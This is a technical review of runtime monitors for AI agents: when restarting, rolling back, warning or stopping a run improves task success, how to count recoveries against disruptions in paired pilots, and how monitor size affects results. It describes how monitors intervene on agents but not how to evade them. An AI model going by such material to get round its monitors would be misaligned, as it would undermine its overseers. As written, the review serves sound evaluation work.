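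Rolling back more often did not reliably help. An older method, GA-Rollback, rolled back about three times per ScienceWorld task, while the new system did so about once. Averaged over three benchmarks, GA-Rollback raised the weakest worker's success rate slightly, from 39.2% to 41.0%, but lowered the rates of the other two. DeepSeek-V3's success rate fell from 62.9% to 47.7%.

Simulations are easy to restore exactly, but real systems often are not. According to *AgentRewind* (2026), GA-Rollback needs an environment that it can replay, and WebRollback covers only browser navigation. Tools that save a sandbox's files and running processes extend rollback to coding work, but restoring a checkpoint cannot undo a sent email.

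### When a restart pays

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, give a simple formula for the value of a restart. Let s be the chance that the current run succeeds if it continues, and let R be the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds with the remaining budget. TPR, the true alarm rate, is the share of would-be failures that trigger an alarm. FPR, the false alarm rate, is the share of would-be successes that do. (The paper writes q for s, p for R, τ for TPR and φ for FPR.)

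Every alarm triggers a restart, which has two effects:

- A share (1 − s)TPR of all runs would have failed and gets a second chance. This adds R(1 − s)TPR successes.
- A share s·FPR would have succeeded and has to start over. This loses (1 − R)s·FPR successes.

Subtracting the loss from the gain and rearranging gives

gain = R[(1 − s)TPR + s·FPR] − s·FPR.

The bracket is the share of runs restarted, so the formula is the successes that restarts produce minus the successes they throw away.

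If a worker succeeds half the time and its monitor has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the monitor correctly classifies 90% of runs, and the gain is 0.5R − 0.05.

| Success rate of a fresh attempt (R) | Change in success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | −5 points |
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | +35 points |

The same monitor can therefore do harm or a lot of good depending on R, which its accuracy doesn't measure. A better worker also makes restarts harder to justify. If s rises to 0.9, the same monitor breaks even only when R reaches 0.5, because half of its alarms now flag runs that would have succeeded.

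The formula assumes that restarting restores the original state, that the new run's outcome doesn't depend on the abandoned run, and that monitoring uses none of the budget. It also applies to one task at a time. A monitor mostly flags runs on hard tasks, where a fresh attempt is also likely to fail, so a developer can't use the worker's average success rate as R.

### The SymPy study

Jain and Vedam also ran a coding agent 194 times on 19 issues from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, but did not test a monitor. In the main comparison, the program restarted any attempt that had not succeeded after 16 of its 30 model calls, leaving 14 for the new attempt.

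On the first seven issues, the model GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 82.86% of the time without restarts and an estimated 85.14% with them, a gain of 2.29 points. The estimate comes from replaying five recorded attempts per issue. All of the gain comes from one failed attempt. It was the only one of the five on its issue still running at call 16, and the other four had solved the issue within 14 calls. The contribution to the average is

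1/7 × 1/5 × 4/5 = 2.29%.

The same cut-off reduced DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 68.57% to 26.29%. DeepSeek solved many of the same issues but usually needed about 20 calls or more. The restart therefore interrupted attempts that were on course to succeed and left too few calls for new attempts to succeed.

Luna's gain didn't recur on new issues. On seven of them, every attempt succeeded by call 15, so the restart never happened. On five harder ones, only one of 25 attempts succeeded, at call 23, and the cut-off would have prevented that success. Over all 19 issues, restarting changed Luna's success by −0.21 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

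Jain and Vedam then audited 130 of the runs to see whether the data could justify a restart on any particular issue. Of the 156 combinations of issue, model and decision time they considered, 103 had at least one attempt still running. The audit would recommend restarting or continuing only if the confidence intervals for their success rates didn't overlap, and it could not recommend either in any of the 103 cases. Each issue had at most five attempts, and under the same rule even 89 straight failures would not be enough to show that a success rate is below 10%. The audit therefore had too few runs to show whether restarts work.

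### Cold restarts on a fixed budget

A much larger study points to the same conclusion for cold restarts, which keep nothing from the old run. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) used 147,002 recorded coding runs from four combinations of model and agent software to simulate stopping a run after 20,000 tokens and replacing it with another recorded attempt at the same task. A single token limit covered both the stopped run and its replacement.

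In 216 of the 224 settings tested, continuing a run solved more tasks with fewer tokens than restarting. Seven settings were ties, and in the other, restarting gained less than 0.01 points but used more tokens. In a typical setting with a 75,000-token limit, continuing solved 28.7% of tasks, while restarting the half of runs predicted least likely to succeed solved 20.7%.

The early part of a run turned out to say a lot more about the task than about the attempt. When Srinivasan and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, their predictors had an AUROC of about 0.50 at 20,000 tokens, no better than guessing. TPR and FPR are then equal within each task. If both equal a, the formula reduces to

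gain = a(R − s).

A restart helps only if a fresh attempt is more likely to succeed than the current one. That is unlikely when the fresh attempt has to repeat 20,000 tokens of exploration on a smaller budget. The signal improved later, reaching 0.56 at 60,000 tokens in the largest dataset, but by then little of the budget remained.

### Restarting with the old edits

FailFast-RestartSmart, built by Wang, Lyu and colleagues, restarts runs that its monitor predicts will fail. The monitor, FailFast, has 0.6 billion parameters and bases its prediction on the issue and the last eight steps. After an alarm, RestartSmart lets the worker finish its current edit, then starts a new run with a fresh budget, a clean conversation and unmodified code. It saves the old edits as an optional patch, which the worker can inspect, apply or remove. RestartSmart warns the worker that the patch may be wrong and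 tells it to reproduce the bug first.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 bugs with five runs each. Qwen3.6-27B fixed 66.6% without restarts. With the monitor set to allow false alarms on about 25% of successful runs, it interrupted 194 of the 500 runs. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Cold restart | Restart with old edits |
|---|---|---|
| Rescued, of 114 runs that would have failed | 23 | 33 |
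| Lost, of 80 runs that would have succeeded | 22 | 7 |
| Bugs fixed | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Extra tokens | 18.2% | 43.8% |

The old edits helped in both groups, but they helped more after false alarms, because an interrupted run that was about to succeed often already contained a good fix that the new run could use. The program lost 8.8% of the falsely interrupted runs when it waited for the edit to settle, and 18.8% when it cut them off immediately.

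The cold restarts also show why R has to be estimated from the runs that trigger alarms. At the worker's usual success rate of 66.6%, 194 fresh attempts would have produced about 129 successes, for a gain of nearly 10 points. They produced 81, only one more than the restarts had discarded.

With the old edits, the gains ranged from 3.0 to 5.2 points across three workers and two alarm settings, and all were statistically significant. Among individual workers, the advantage over a cold restart was significant only for Qwen3.6-27B. Weaker workers may make less use of the old edits. At the stricter alarm setting, Qwen3.5-9B lost 11 of 24 falsely interrupted runs, while Qwen3.6-27B lost 5 of 33.

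### Why restart results don't compare directly

These studies all test some way of returning to an earlier point, but they keep different things and allow different budgets.

| Study and response | What survives | Budget for the new attempt | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and Vedam, fixed cut-off | nothing | the rest of 30 calls | +2.3 points for Luna, −42.3 for DeepSeek, on the first seven issues |
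| Jain and Vedam, conversation reset | all files, plus a short summary | the rest of 60 calls | 1 of 20 runs succeeded without it, 0 of 20 with it |
| Srinivasan and colleagues, cold restart | nothing | the rest of 75,000 tokens | −5 to −8 points |
| Wang and colleagues, cold restart | nothing | fresh | +0.2 to +2.6 points |
| Wang and colleagues, restart with edits | an optional patch | fresh | +3.0 to +5.2 points |
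| Yu and colleagues, rollback with notes | work before the checkpoint, plus notes | the rest of the original allowance | +4.6 to +7.8 points |

Budget alone could explain much of the gap between the negative and positive results. A fresh budget gives an unlucky run a full second attempt, while a shared one leaves the replacement only what the first attempt didn't use. A fair comparison would count the extra tokens in the total for the system that used them.

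The calculation depends on what survives the restart. If the new run can use old edits, its chance of success depends on how good those edits were, so no single R applies to both good and bad runs. The gain is then the average, over all runs, of A × (outcome after restart − outcome if continued), where A is 1 if the monitor raised an alarm and 0 otherwise, and each outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Measuring the outcome after restart requires testing that particular kind of restart.

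Keeping the files does not always help. The conversation reset in the table applied after a worker made three invalid tool calls in a row. It eliminated the runs that ended in this error, but the workers kept their possibly wrong edits, used up all 60 calls and still failed, and average cost rose by 57%. With RestartSmart, the worker instead started from clean code and could choose whether to apply the old edits.

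### Stopping a run

Stopping a run is equivalent to restarting it with R = 0, so it can't raise the success rate. The formula gives a loss of s·FPR. With the monitor set to allow about 5% false alarms, stopping Qwen3.6-27B's flagged runs would save 20.4% of its tokens. It would also end 16 of the 333 runs that would otherwise have succeeded, lowering the success rate from 66.6% to 63.4%.

Stopping does much less harm if the worker has already finished. *EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this by asking the worker's own model, after each edit or test, how confident it is that the bug is fixed. The system also gives the model a summary of how an agent solved a similar issue in the past. It ends the run if confidence is high enough. For agents that write several candidate patches, it also stops asking for more when confidence is very low, and the agent chooses from the patches it already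 has.

Across three coding agents and two models, EET cut costs by 19% to 55%, and the share of bugs fixed never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points. Fixed limits on the number of steps saved more, 41% on average, but reduced the share of bugs fixed by 10.7 points.

The past examples seem essential to stopping safely. Guo and colleagues tested this on one agent, Trae Agent with GPT-5-mini, by removing each part in turn. Without the examples, the agent fixed 10.4 percentage points fewer bugs. With the examples but no early stopping, it fixed 0.4 points more than the original agent but cost 3% more, whereas with both it cost 28% less. A low confidence score does not prove that a patch will fail, because 9% to 14% of patches scoring below 40 out of 100 passed the tests, depending on the agent and model.

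### Telling or asking a person

Some errors cannot be fixed, including 15 of the 129 in *SecondChance*. The useful response is to tell the user what happened. Without a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol did this in 74% of its runs on customer requests, while no other model did it in more than 6%. A monitor should therefore report these errors to the user itself instead of relying on the worker.

Telling a person about a correction afterwards takes fewer model calls than asking first. When GPT-6.1-sol was given only the location of the error, it usually made the correction and then told the user, and its full recoveries took a median of 11 model calls. When the repair plan required it to ask first, the median was 15. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's test of permission prompts suggests that asking too often also makes the answers less useful.

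Asking before acting makes sense for actions that nobody can reverse. Dokme and colleagues traced 30 function-calling runs step by step and, for nine errors, identified the moment when repair became impossible. In all nine cases, the erroneous action itself made repair impossible, so any alarm after the call would have come too late.

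## Testing whether intervention helps before turning it on

A monitor can lower a worker's success rate even when most of its alarms are correct, because any kind of intervention saves some runs and makes others fail. To find out which effect is larger, a developer has to run the same tasks with and without the monitor and count how many runs were saved and how many were made to fail.

### Counting recoveries and disruptions

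The developer runs each task twice from the same starting state, once with the monitor and once without. Each pair of runs falls into one of four groups:

| | Fails with the monitor | Succeeds with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without it | A | C (recovery) |
| Succeeds without it | B (disruption) | D |

With N pairs, the success rate is (B + D)/N without the monitor and (C + D)/N with it, so the monitor changes it by (C − B)/N. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express this with three rates:

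- p = (A + C)/N, the baseline failure rate;
- r = C/(A + C), the recovery rate, which is the share of those failures that the monitor turns into successes;
- d = B/(B + D), the disruption rate, which is the share of baseline successes that it turns into failures.

Since C/N equals p·r and B/N equals (1 − p)·d,

change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

This is positive when p·r > (1 − p)·d. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(r + d) > d, so the monitor helps only if

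p > d/(r + d).

For a restart, r is TPR × R and d is FPR × (1 − R), which gives the restart formula from the previous section.

As with restarts, the more reliable the worker, the fewer failures a monitor can fix and the more successes it can disrupt. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), a study of recovery in robots, includes a set of tasks on which successes outnumbered failures 124 to 1. On those tasks, a monitor that turned 1% of the successes into failures would lower the overall success rate even if it rescued every failure.

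### The ALFWorld pilot

Vasudev and colleagues tried this calculation on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulation in which the worker does household chores through text commands. The worker, Qwen-3-8B, failed 89% of the time without the monitor. The monitor recovered about 12% of the failures and disrupted about 56% of the successes, so

break-even point = 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) = 0.82

change in success = 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045.

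The monitor caused more than half of the runs that would have succeeded to fail. But few runs would have succeeded without it, so it rescued more runs than it lost, and the success rate rose by about 4.5 percentage points.

Now suppose a worker with the same r and d fails only 43% of the time:

0.43 × 0.12 − 0.57 × 0.56 = −0.268.

The same monitor would lower this worker's success rate by about 27 points. The example is hypothetical, because r and d rarely stay the same when the tasks change. Qwen does fail 43% of the time on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, but the monitor lowered its success rate there by only 2 to 7 points. In one batch of 100 questions, 7 of 42 failures became successes and 11 of 58 successes became failures, so r was 0.17 and d was 0.19.

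The pilot's estimate of d is also very uncertain. The published rates are consistent with 150 pairs of runs, three per task, in which the baseline succeeded 16 times and the monitor disrupted nine of those successes. The exact 95% confidence interval for nine out of 16 is 30% to 80%, and it should be wider because the same tasks appear three times.

### A live trial of an accurate critic

The monitor in these experiments was a critic, a model that estimates how likely a run is to fail. Vasudev and colleagues trained it from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 7,636 steps from HotPotQA and GAIA runs. They labelled every step with the final outcome of its run, so even a sound step was labelled a failure if the run later failed.

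The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it had not seen in training, ranging from 0.90 to 0.98 depending on the worker. However, the test set contained only 21 tasks, and the score may partly reflect an ability to recognise hard tasks rather than bad steps.

When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the program intervened. In the rollback condition, it undid the worker's latest action and let the worker try again. In the warning condition, it carried out the action and added a general message that the critic expected failure. The program could intervene up to three times per run, and each run had at most 15 actions. The table gives success rates averaged over repeated runs.

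| Benchmark | Worker | No monitor | Rollback | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8.6% |
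| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

On HotPotQA, rollback lowered MiniMax's success rate by 26 points and left GLM's unchanged. MiniMax's losses are far too large to be chance. The other two workers' losses on GAIA are less certain, because with 30 tasks the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more.

The largest statistically significant gain was Qwen's 2.8 points on ALFWorld, from the warning (p = 0.014). Even this result is shaky because it was the best of four variants, and a standard correction for trying four would raise the p-value to about 0.056, unless the published figure already includes one. Rollback gained 2.1 points on the full set, less than half the gain expected from the pilot.

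Vasudev and colleagues also tested a version that rescaled the critic's probabilities to make them less overconfident. This reduced interventions on GLM from 2.50 to 0.73 per task but hardly affected MiniMax, which still received 2.71. They give this as one reason MiniMax suffered more, but it can't explain the results in the table. Those results come from the version without rescaling, in which the two workers received similar numbers of interventions.

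It is more likely that MiniMax was rolled back repeatedly until it ran out of steps. The share of its HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. A tighter cap on interventions, or extra steps after a rollback, might have prevented much of the loss.

Vasudev and colleagues attribute the differences between workers to each worker's ratio of disruptions to recoveries, but their pooled counts for HotPotQA and GAIA don't match the success rates. They count 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM, and 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions for Qwen, which would mean clear gains. For MiniMax they count 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions, which would mean almost no change. The success rates show that an accurate critic can do serious harm, but the counts don't establish why it harms some workers more than others.

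### Harm at the first steps

According to Vasudev and colleagues, every disruption they found came from a run that would have succeeded within its first two steps. One HotPotQA question asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners that can also mean "ghost man". Without the monitor, the worker immediately gave the correct answer, "gweilo". With the monitor, it went through three interventions and answered in Chinese characters instead of the English spelling the question required.

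In another run, the worker immediately identified the actor from *Roseanne* who was in *Scream 2*. The critic's first alarm prompted a search, the search triggered another alarm, and the worker used up its steps without submitting an answer.

Barring interventions before step 2 would let runs like these finish. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that this would recover 2 to 3 percentage points in success rate. But on ALFWorld, a longer delay removed the benefit. When the program could intervene only after step 5, Qwen succeeded 4.3% of the time with rollback and 5.8% with the warning, no better than without a monitor. A minimum step protects quick successes, but it can also block intervention when it would help most, so developers need to test it on their actual tasks.

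### Random and late interventions

Vasudev and colleagues tested whether the critic picked good moments to intervene by comparing it with simpler rules. All of them used rollback, with Qwen working on HotPotQA.

| When the program could intervene | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0% |
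| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| When the critic's estimate exceeded 60% | 51.0% |
| When the critic's estimate exceeded 70% | 54.0% |

At its usual threshold, the critic did only 2 points better than random intervention at the same rate. Waiting until after step 5 to intervene did about as well as the critic's best threshold. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that most of the harm comes from intervening at all, not from choosing the wrong moments.

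The size of the critic's advantage is uncertain, though. The same setting that scored 51.0% here scored 54.7% in the main experiment, which would put it nearly 6 points ahead of chance. Still, none of these rules beat leaving the worker alone, and neither did any of the six thresholds tested, from 40% to 90%.

### The ceiling with perfect prediction

A perfect critic would intervene only on runs that were going to fail, so d would be zero and the formula would reduce to p·r. On HotPotQA with rollback, Vasudev and colleagues estimate that such a critic would gain 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. These estimates are one reason they doubt that a better predictor would help much. Their 14-billion-parameter critic also didn't predict failures any better.

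But the ceiling applies only to this response. Qwen's 7.7 points correspond to rescuing 18% of its failures. A response that rescued half of them would have a ceiling of 21.5 points. Undoing one action or adding a generic warning gives the worker very little information. The experiments didn't include a specific correction from a separate model or a rollback that keeps notes.

They did test a more detailed message, which the worker's own model wrote about the action that triggered the alarm. Compared with the generic warning, this message raised Qwen's success on HotPotQA from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its baseline, and lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. More detail therefore isn't always better, at least when the worker's own model supplies it.

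The share of failures an intervention can rescue also depends on the type of failure. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, tested several interventions in nearly 900,000 runs. One returned errors to the worker and allowed up to three retries. On three question-answering benchmarks with Qwen3.5-9B, this rescued 24% to 77% of failures that had left a visible error, but less than 2% of those that hadn't. Many of these rescues only fixed the format of the answer. On spreadsheet tasks, it rescued 21.5% of failures with a visible error and 17.4% of those without, so a visible error made much less difference.

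For workers that are easily disrupted, Vasudev and colleagues suggest letting the worker finish two runs and picking the better one instead of intervening. With a perfect judge, this would gain 11.0 points for Qwen and MiniMax and 6.7 for GLM. But when one run succeeded and the other failed, the critic picked the successful one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. These samples are tiny, but they give no reason to assume that choosing between finished runs is easy.

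### Recoveries that would have happened anyway

If a task fails without the monitor and succeeds with it, the difference may be due to chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each coding agent ten times on the same 500 tasks, with no changes between runs. An agent's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which should make it choose the most likely token every time, didn't remove the variation.

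Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, measured this luck directly by adding a second unmonitored run. Their worker was a model controlling a simulated robot, and their monitor took over briefly when the robot stalled. On a task that involved hitting a block with a hammer, the results were:

| | With the monitor | Plain re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that became successes | 63.5% | 43.2% |
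| Successes that became failures | 29.1% | 36.8% |
| Change in success | +13.5 points | 0 |

About two-thirds of the apparent recovery rate was therefore luck. The net gain of 13.5 points is still a fair estimate, because luck produces as many disruptions as recoveries on average.

The plain re-run also shows why r and d don't carry over from one setting to another. Its break-even point is 0.368/(0.432 + 0.368) = 0.46, which is exactly the baseline failure rate. A monitor that does nothing has zero gain, so its break-even point always equals the baseline failure rate. If the worker improves, the break-even point moves too, so a developer can't measure r and d once and then update only p.

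Sheng and colleagues detected no gain on the other three tasks they tested. On the hammer task, a fixed timer that moved the robot back to an earlier position gained 15.3 points, and they detected no difference between this and the learned system. A random trigger tests whether the monitor intervenes at the right times. To test whether a more elaborate correction is worth having, developers can compare it with a simple response such as moving the robot back.

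If the program can save and restore the exact state of a run, it can continue the run from the same point with and without the intervention, which removes much of the luck from the comparison. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with ALFWorld runs in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, testing a "refresh" that queries the environment for its current state. Over 106 tasks, the refresh caused 2 recoveries and 6 disruptions when the worker's information was already correct, and 17 recoveries and 10 disruptions when it was two steps out of date.

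In a separate test with outdated information, refreshing the information rescued ten tasks. Eight of them still succeeded when the program ran the refresh query but hid the answer from the worker, so the extra step in the conversation apparently accounted for most of the rescues. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have credited the new information.

### Predicting whether help will work

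Intervening may not help even when a run is likely to fail, because some runs can't be rescued. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) used branching to compare three options at each chosen point in a run: let the worker continue, hand the task to an expert, or quit. Among ALFWorld states where the predicted chance of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. Rescaling the probabilities can't separate these cases, because it leaves the states in the same order.

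Zhang and colleagues then trained a controller on the outcomes of the different branches. On 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over after a handover, the results were:

| How the system decided | Tasks handed over | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted failure | 48% | 37% |
| Predicted value of each option | 35% | 45% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |

This suggests that the critic in *The Intervention Paradox* had problems partly because its labels recorded whether a run failed, not whether a rollback or a warning would have prevented the failure. Collecting labels that record the effect of intervening roughly doubles the compute needed for the runs used for training, and the benefit was small on two reasoning benchmarks, where the available intervention was weaker.

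Xiao and colleagues trained a similar selector to decide when to refresh. Over 300 runs, it produced 11 recoveries and 2 disruptions, raising success from 70.3% to 73.3%. A detector that looked only for faulty information, and acted about as often, produced 6 recoveries and no disruptions, so the selector's lead was only one percentage point and could be chance.

### A pilot of 50 to 100 tasks

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before turning a monitor on. Combining their advice with the controls above gives the following procedure:

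1. Choose tasks that resemble the real workload and have a reliable test of success. Fix the worker, its tools, the monitor, the alarm threshold and the response before looking at any results.
2. Run each task without intervention, but let the monitor log the alarms it would have raised. This gives the baseline failure rate, the alarm rate and the steps at which successful runs finish.
3. Set a minimum step before intervening, starting with step 2, and a cap on interventions per run. *AgentTether* (2026) also enforces a gap between interventions and avoids sending the same correction twice.
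4. Run each task three more times: once more without intervention, once with the monitor, and once with the same response at random moments. The random version should intervene as often as the monitor and respect the same minimum step.
5. Count the recoveries and disruptions in each comparison with the first run, and calculate the change in success with a confidence interval.
6. Add up the cost of every run, including the monitor's own calls.

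If the budget allows, a version without the minimum step would show whether the delay prevents useful interventions.

The analysis should compare results task by task. Suppose that in a pilot of 100 tasks, the monitor recovers 12 runs and disrupts 4, raising success from 50% to 58%. The standard error of that 8-point gain is about 7 points if the runs with and without the monitor are treated as separate groups, but about 4 if they are paired by task. This is why *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired comparisons. The analysis should also group repeated runs of the same task, because they aren't independent evidence.

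Even so, the 8-point gain is inconclusive. Only the 16 tasks whose outcome changed are evidence of the effect's direction, and an exact test on their 12–4 split gives p = 0.08. For samples this small, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual normal-based confidence intervals and finds that bootstrap intervals also perform poorly. Exact or Bayesian methods are more reliable.

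Severe harm is much easier to detect. If a monitor disrupted 15 of 50 tasks and recovered 2, a loss of 26 points, the same test would give p = 0.002. A small pilot is therefore useful for catching harm as severe as MiniMax's, but it is unlikely to confirm a gain of 2 or 3 points.

### Counting what the monitor costs

The monitor reads every run, including those that don't need it. If it adds 3 cents to each run and raises the success rate by 2.8 percentage points, each additional success costs about $1.07 in monitoring. The worker's cost also changes, because rollbacks add steps and breaking loops saves them. The developer should also count added waiting time and any interruptions to users.

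Jin and colleagues found that returning errors to the worker barely changed the typical number of tokens used and never lowered a score by 5 points or more. Asking the worker to revise its work without telling it whether the work was correct roughly doubled token use but raised the score by at least 5 points in only 7 of 96 comparisons.

The developer might get more from spending the same money on a second attempt or a better worker. Jin and colleagues used 20 labelled tasks from each benchmark to choose between two worker models, and got better results at lower cost than always using the stronger model. Choosing separately for each task did not beat a simple fixed set-up, so deciding by type of work may be enough.

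### When to switch the monitor off

It is reasonable to turn interventions on only if the whole confidence interval for the change in success is above zero and the gain is large enough to justify intervening. If the interval includes zero, the monitor can keep logging alarms without acting while the developer collects more pairs. If the whole interval is below zero, the developer should drop the response or try a different one. If intervening at random moments works just as well, the developer doesn't need a model to choose when to intervene.

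After launch, the developer can keep a random share of runs unmonitored and switch interventions off if the monitored runs start to do worse than the unmonitored ones. Real users' sessions can't easily be repeated, so the developer has to compare groups of runs instead of matched pairs, which takes far more data. Nanda and colleagues ran a live comparison at Meta, but they didn't measure whether the worker completed its task correctly. To learn whether a monitor raises success, a developer also needs to check a sample of finished work.

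A new worker model needs a new pilot, because it may avoid failures the old model had. Anthropic describes such a change in a system where one agent builds an application and another tests it. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the builder, the tester caught significant problems throughout the work. Opus 4.6 could do more of the work reliably alone, and on those parts the tester became "unnecessary overhead". The tester still found missing features in the hardest parts. In a music program, for example, the record button didn't record anything. In a case like this, a developer could switch the monitor off for routine tasks and keep it for the ones the worker still often gets wrong.

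## Choosing the size of the monitor

A larger monitor usually costs more per check and takes longer to answer, so it is worth using only if the worker completes more tasks as a result. The ideal test would change only the monitor's size and count the completed tasks. The available studies each do only part of this. Some vary size but measure only prediction, while others measure results but compare models that differ in much more than size.

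### A 14-billion-parameter critic against a 0.6-billion one

Vasudev and colleagues made the cleanest comparison. They trained a 14-billion-parameter critic with the same data and settings as the 0.6-billion-parameter critic from their live trial. The larger critic had an AUROC of 0.905, compared with 0.936 for the smaller one.

They then tried three other settings for the larger critic. They trained each critic by adjusting a small set of weights added to the original model, and the rank in the table determines the number of added weights.

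| Critic | Rank | Learning rate | AUROC, all runs | Qwen-3-8B's runs | GLM-4.7's runs | MiniMax-M2.1's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16 | 0.0002 | 0.936 | 0.982 | 0.966 | 0.897 |
| 14B, same settings | 16 | 0.0002 | 0.905 | 0.986 | 0.949 | 0.879 |
| 14B | 16 | 0.00005 | 0.927 | 0.980 | 0.948 | 0.891 |
| 14B | 64 | 0.00005 | 0.752 | 0.918 | 0.509 | 0.700 |
| 14B | 8 | 0.00002 | 0.901 | 0.957 | 0.929 | 0.857 |

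Vasudev and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the training data, which came from 158 tasks on two benchmarks. With so few tasks, a larger critic can learn quirks of those tasks instead of general signs of failure. The rank-64 result fits this explanation, because the critic with the most freedom to adapt was barely better than guessing on GLM's runs. If they are right, a larger critic might still do better with more varied data.

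The gap is uncertain because the 1,372 steps in the test set come from only 21 tasks. Steps from the same task are not independent, so a few unusual tasks could produce a difference of 0.03. On Qwen's runs, the larger critic was slightly ahead when both had the same settings. Vasudev and colleagues never used a 14-billion-parameter critic live. The smaller critic mostly lowered success in their live trial, and nobody knows whether a larger one would have disrupted fewer runs.

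Both critics also return only a probability. A large model's main advantage may be working out what went wrong and how to fix it, which this comparison doesn't test.

*Trust No Tool* (2026) found something similar when it trained six models the same way to judge the feedback that tools return. Five had 7 or 8 billion parameters and one had 32 billion. On 9,216 episodes from outside benchmarks, Mistral-7B beat the other five, including the largest, with 56.9 on the study's combined score. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 50.3. The six models come from several families with different original training, so this comparison doesn't isolate size either.

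### Scoring a monitor by replaying the run

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scored monitors by what their interventions achieved. The workers handled tasks in a simulated back office for an online shop, such as compensating customers for late deliveries or refunding recalled products. A program checked the final state of the shop's systems, including every refund to the cent, so the scores didn't depend on a judge model.

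To score an intervention, the program:

1. restores the state just before the chosen step, by repeating the recorded actions and confirming that every tool result matches the recording;
2. runs the monitor's replacement action instead of the worker's;
3. lets the same worker continue alone, five times;
4. restores the same state again, runs the worker's original action, and lets the worker continue five more times.

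The last step is a placebo. It measures how often the worker would have succeeded from that point without a correction. The score is

effect = (successes after the replacement − successes after the original action) / 5,

which Canale and Soulis average over runs and report in percentage points. The placebo matters a lot. When they replayed the workers' own actions from random steps of the failed runs, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, and a study without a placebo would have credited those successes to the monitor.

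One failed run shows how much the choice of step and action can matter. The worker had paid a customer compensation for late deliveries but sent an incomplete email. Canale and Soulis showed the finished run to 13 models and asked each for one correction. Nine rewrote the email at step 43. The worker then succeeded in four or five of its five continuations, compared with one of five in the placebo, so these corrections scored up to +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund at step 42. The worker then failed all five times, compared with three successes in five placebo runs from the same point, so this correction scored −60 points.

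The monitor can't use the replacement action to advise the worker, because the program discards some free-text fields, such as the reason for a refund, and shortens others. The scores therefore measure how well a model chooses an action and when to take it, and may not apply to monitors that send written instructions.

### Five monitors in live runs

For the live test, Canale and Soulis used 62 runs heading for failure and 25 heading for success. They kept a failing run only if the worker had failed at least two of three attempts at the task and rarely recovered when they replayed its own action. Each monitor read the run as it unfolded and saw every irreversible action before it took effect. The irreversible actions were refunds, cancellations, emails, stock adjustments and the final declaration that the task was finished. The monitor could replace one action per run and didn't know how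 the run would end. The net score deducts five points for each intervention.

| Monitor | Intervened in failing runs | Intervened in succeeding runs | Effect on failing runs | Net score, all runs | Output tokens per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | +45.5 | +29.1 | 5,906 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | +43.5 | +27.5 | 8,660 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | +35.5 | +21.7 | 1,732 |
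| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | +32.9 | +19.7 | 1,766 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | +30.6 | +18.1 | 1,008 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with downloadable weights, was statistically indistinguishable from the leader. It did significantly better than GPT-6.1 Sol, which Canale and Soulis describe as a frontier model.

The monitors differed much more in how much their interventions helped than in how often they intervened. All five intervened in nearly every failing run, yet their effects ranged from +30.6 to +45.5 points. DeepSeek and Sol intervened in the same number of failing runs and the same number of succeeding ones, but DeepSeek's effect was 13 points larger. Claude Haiku 5.5 would look like the best detector, with one missed failure and one false alarm, but it came third. How and when the monitors intervened evidently mattered more than whether they noticed a problem.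 A monitor could also have intervened for the wrong reason, without finding the real mistake.

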